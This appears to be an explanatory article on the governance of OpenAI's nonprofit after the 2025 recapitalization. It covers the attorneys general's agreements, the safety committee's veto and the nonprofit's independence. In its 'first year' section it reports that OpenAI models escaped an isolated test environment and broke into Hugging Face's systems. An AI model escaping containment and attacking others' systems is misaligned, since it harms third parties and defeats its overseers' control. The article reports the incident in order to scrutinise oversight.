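Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health and for what OpenAI calls AI resilience, which includes reducing AI's risks. By comparison, Wiblin's 10% a year would be nearly $17 billion a year, based on the end-of-2025 figure. He had warned that fields such as AI governance cannot use $10 billion at once, so a slow start is not necessarily a failure. But he and Chan Loui had wanted the money available before AGI, and most of the Foundation's wealth is still in the shares of a private company. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027,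 which should make those shares easier to sell.

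## Control of the company and the attorneys general

After the October 2025 recapitalization, the nonprofit owned 26% of the company and, according to OpenAI, still controlled it. Chan Loui had always thought the nonprofit's position inside the company was worth more than any payment, so her analysis depends heavily on the terms of that control, which two attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI.

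### The two attorneys general

The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, and the state's law sets its directors' duties. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, protects charitable assets in the state, where OpenAI operates. His office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI bases this authority on a state law that also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. Roughly, Delaware oversees the purpose and the board's duties while California oversees the assets, but the roles overlap because California also checks that charities follow their founding documents.

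Chan Loui was used to California stepping in on large transactions, since charities there must give notice of them. Delaware is usually "pretty hands off", so its continued interest surprised her more. She thought OpenAI's complete about-face on its purpose might be the reason.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Altman and board chair Bret Taylor credited conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. OpenAI (2025) repeated this in a letter to Bonta's office ten days later and described the decision as the nonprofit board's own. Jennings's office attributed the change more directly to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

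Public pressure had also grown that spring. In April, Not For Private Gain sent the attorneys general an open letter against the plan, signed by three Nobel laureates, among others. Chan Loui found it very persuasive but had not expected OpenAI to change course within weeks. "Honestly, I was surprised," she said in Tech Brew's *What OpenAI’s profit pivot might mean for its future* (2025).

The announcement left out most of the details. Fortune (2025) reported that Taylor would not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. He said the nonprofit would choose the company's directors, who at first would probably be the same people as its own. In *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, an 80,000 Hours interview from the following day, Chan Loui noticed that OpenAI had promised the nonprofit a "large" shareholding without calling it the largest or a majority. She correctly inferred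 that it would be a minority stake.

OpenAI still needed a deal. According to ProMarket (2025), SoftBank could cut its $40 billion investment to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year, and Microsoft had not yet approved the new plan. Chan Loui thought this gave the nonprofit some bargaining power, because it was giving up a lot and investors would get a much more normal company in return.

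### Control without a majority of the shares

Under the old structure, the nonprofit could give the business direct instructions through the general partner. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, it would be one shareholder among several. Wiblin had assumed that the nonprofit's only option would then be to call a shareholders' meeting and try to win a vote to dismiss the chief executive.

Chan Loui disagreed because she did not define control by the number of shares. "What we care about in terms of control is how they develop AI," she said. The nonprofit could hold a special class of shares with extra votes or sign a contract giving it a veto over certain decisions. She thought a contract might work better, since the nonprofit would want to sell some shares without giving up its authority.

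She saw this as a fair exchange for investors. They would get ordinary shares with no profit cap, and the nonprofit would keep the final say on safe development but would not control everyday products. If investors refused even that, she thought, OpenAI did not intend to develop AI in the way it claimed.

Wiblin objected that owners rarely overrule particular business decisions and usually exercise control by replacing the chief executive, so the nonprofit might lose little if it kept only that power. Chan Loui thought the ability to stop or slow a specific project would be more workable.

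Altman's dismissal in November 2023 supports her argument. The board alleged, among other things, that he had not communicated adequately with it about product development, but pressure from investors and employees soon brought him back. By November 2024, seven of the nonprofit's nine directors had served for less than a year, according to 80,000 Hours. The board had full legal power to dismiss him, but using it put the whole company at risk. Delaying one model would have been a much smaller step and easier for a board to carry out.

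Chan Loui said the episode "really exposed" the structure's vulnerabilities. Her biggest question afterwards was whether directors would get "full and candid information" about how the company was developing its technology.

### Her tests of control

In the May interview and in comments to the press that month, Chan Loui described what would make the nonprofit's control real:

- The charitable purpose comes ahead of profit.
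- The nonprofit can slow or stop dangerous work.
- A majority of directors are independent, with no indirect financial interests, such as a stake in one of OpenAI's business partners.
- The nonprofit has its own resources and experts to advise it on what is dangerous or beneficial.
- The board gets full information through "a well-defined process".
- Perhaps an outside body appoints some directors or monitors the board. She suggested academics or an AI watchdog with no stake in a competitor.

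Chan Loui also wanted to know who would choose the directors' successors. The attorneys general had the most leverage before the deal closed, she said, because afterwards they could influence the company only through the nonprofit. Wiblin warned that if the contracts were badly written, an attorney general could order the nonprofit to do its job and find that it no longer had the power to do so.

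### The October 2025 agreements

California's memorandum is dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions by OpenAI and found nearly all of them in both documents. The main difference is that only California's memorandum covers the location of OpenAI's headquarters.

Chan Loui does not appear to have published a comparison of these terms with her tests, so the ratings below are not hers. They cover only the commitments in the agreements.

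| Her test | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose ahead of profit | Partly met | Guaranteed only for safety and security |
| Power to slow or stop work | Met for releases | Less clear for training and internal testing |
| No indirect financial interests | Partly met | Broader definition, but the company's board applies it |
| Own staff and experts | Partly met | Free support, but from the company |
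| Full information | Partly met | Depends on what executives tell the company's board |
| Outside appointees | Unmet | No outside seats, only meetings with officials |

**Directors.** The nonprofit holds a special class of shares, Class N, whose powers do not depend on its 26% stake. As long as it keeps these shares, it has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not call that power "sole", so others may be able to remove them too. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most new kinds of shares that vote on directors. This arrangement is close to the special share class Chan Loui had described.

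**Safety ahead of shareholders.** The company has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so investors have notice of it. That matters because Wiblin had suggested that investors might sue if the company put its mission first, and Chan Loui had answered that the limits on their rights should be clear from the start.

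Directors may weigh profit against the mission on issues other than safety and security. Decisions about prices or access could affect whether AGI "benefits all of humanity" without counting as safety issues. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. This contract provides Chan Loui's other method, a contractual veto.

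The nonprofit's board had already granted most of this authority in September 2024. The agreements made it harder to take away by requiring the nonprofit to warn California's attorney general before any material change. They explicitly mention halting releases. The contract, which is not public, probably determines whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all of its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. This is an improvement, but it would not have solved the problem of 2023, when the directors complained that Altman had not told them enough. The memorandum does not require executives to report particular kinds of incident to Kolter.

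**Staff.** The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its employees, research and models without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. These terms are generous, but Chan Loui wanted the nonprofit to have its own experts. Employees borrowed from the company would be checking their own employer's work.

Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. All the others could also serve on the company's board.

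A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. This is much better than the old definition, which was based only on equity and which Chan Loui had criticised. But the company's board decides who qualifies, and the requirement does not apply to the nonprofit's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties, some of it given by the company's own chief compliance officer.

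The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The notice gives them time to go to court but does not give them a veto. California may hire experts to review these transactions at the nonprofit's expense. Its officials can also meet members of the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court hears any disputes.

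OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters in California, subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law, and to give notice before moving either one. Chan Loui did not make location a test, but it still matters for oversight because California's authority over a Delaware charity depends on the charity's business or assets in the state.

### The cases for and against the deal

Jennings said she aimed to put the safety mission first, keep the nonprofit in control and have it treated fairly. Her review took more than a year and used independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. She argued that the commitments let OpenAI remain a global innovator while strengthening the safeguards on its technology. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company.

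The officials' case is strong if the alternative was OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. Even Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, which called the loss of the profit caps enormous, described the deal as a relative win on governance. Horwitz noted that California's agreement included key provisions for the mission to guide OpenAI's operations, according to a summary by the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits.

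Most critics focused on the shared directors. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the news outlet CalMatters. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the safety committee needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", but said much would depend on its members and their relationship to OpenAI.

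Bell preferred the California health insurance conversions of the 1990s, which produced separately governed foundations, as she explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Chan Loui most wanted to protect the nonprofit's position inside the company, which it would have lost by becoming completely separate and independent.

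A charity may be able to control a company and still have an independent board. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation controls a major drug company and, according to the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, has a fully independent board. Taylor has defended the close ties between OpenAI's nonprofit and the company by arguing that the company's success makes the nonprofit's shares more valuable. That is a reason for the nonprofit to own shares, but not for the two boards to have the same directors.

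Chan Loui's main public lists do not include her view of the final deal. UCLA Law's list of her publications and press interviews has nothing about OpenAI after May 2025. Her centre's news page mentions that she and Aprill were commenting on the Musk trial in April 2026, but does not quote her.

### The first year

The safety committee has used its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has real authority, although the public does not know which models were delayed or what worried the committee.

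A harder test came on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server in early July, the company patched it and resumed the tests.

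OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The suspicion is reasonable, but the rule applies to directors, and no public evidence shows that these decisions reached them. If they did not, the failure was that the directors lacked information, which had been Chan Loui's main worry since 2023. The attack also took place during internal testing, where the committee's power to intervene is less clear than for releases.

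The nonprofit did not make its first full-time hires until March 2026 and still had no chief executive as of September. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone overseeing the company full-time. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This description is strange because a committee of the nonprofit can overrule the company on safety. It is also close to the role that Chan Loui had feared the nonprofit would have under the December plan.

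In July 2026 two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. The companies they run are significant OpenAI customers. On 9 September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board alone. That met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026.

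The same review lists financial ties of the kind Chan Loui wanted to rule out. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held equity. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI total more than $2 billion. Chan Loui's test was whether directors had such interests at all, though the ties do not prove that any director acted improperly. OpenAI has not said which directors it considers independent.

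Enforcement has so far consisted of investigations. California's attorney general is examining the Hugging Face incident, and in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents. Not For Private Gain's September review mentions no action by either attorney general to enforce the agreements themselves. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and it had not published the first by the time of that review.

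The next major change is likely to be a stock market listing. Altman called this "the most likely path" on the day the recapitalization closed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. A listing would not automatically end the nonprofit's control, because its special rights last as long as it holds the Class N shares. But new investors might press it to give up those rights, just as earlier investors pressed it to drop the profit cap. The nonprofit's board would decide whether to do so, and the attorneys general would get 21 days' notice of any change that materially reduced those rights.
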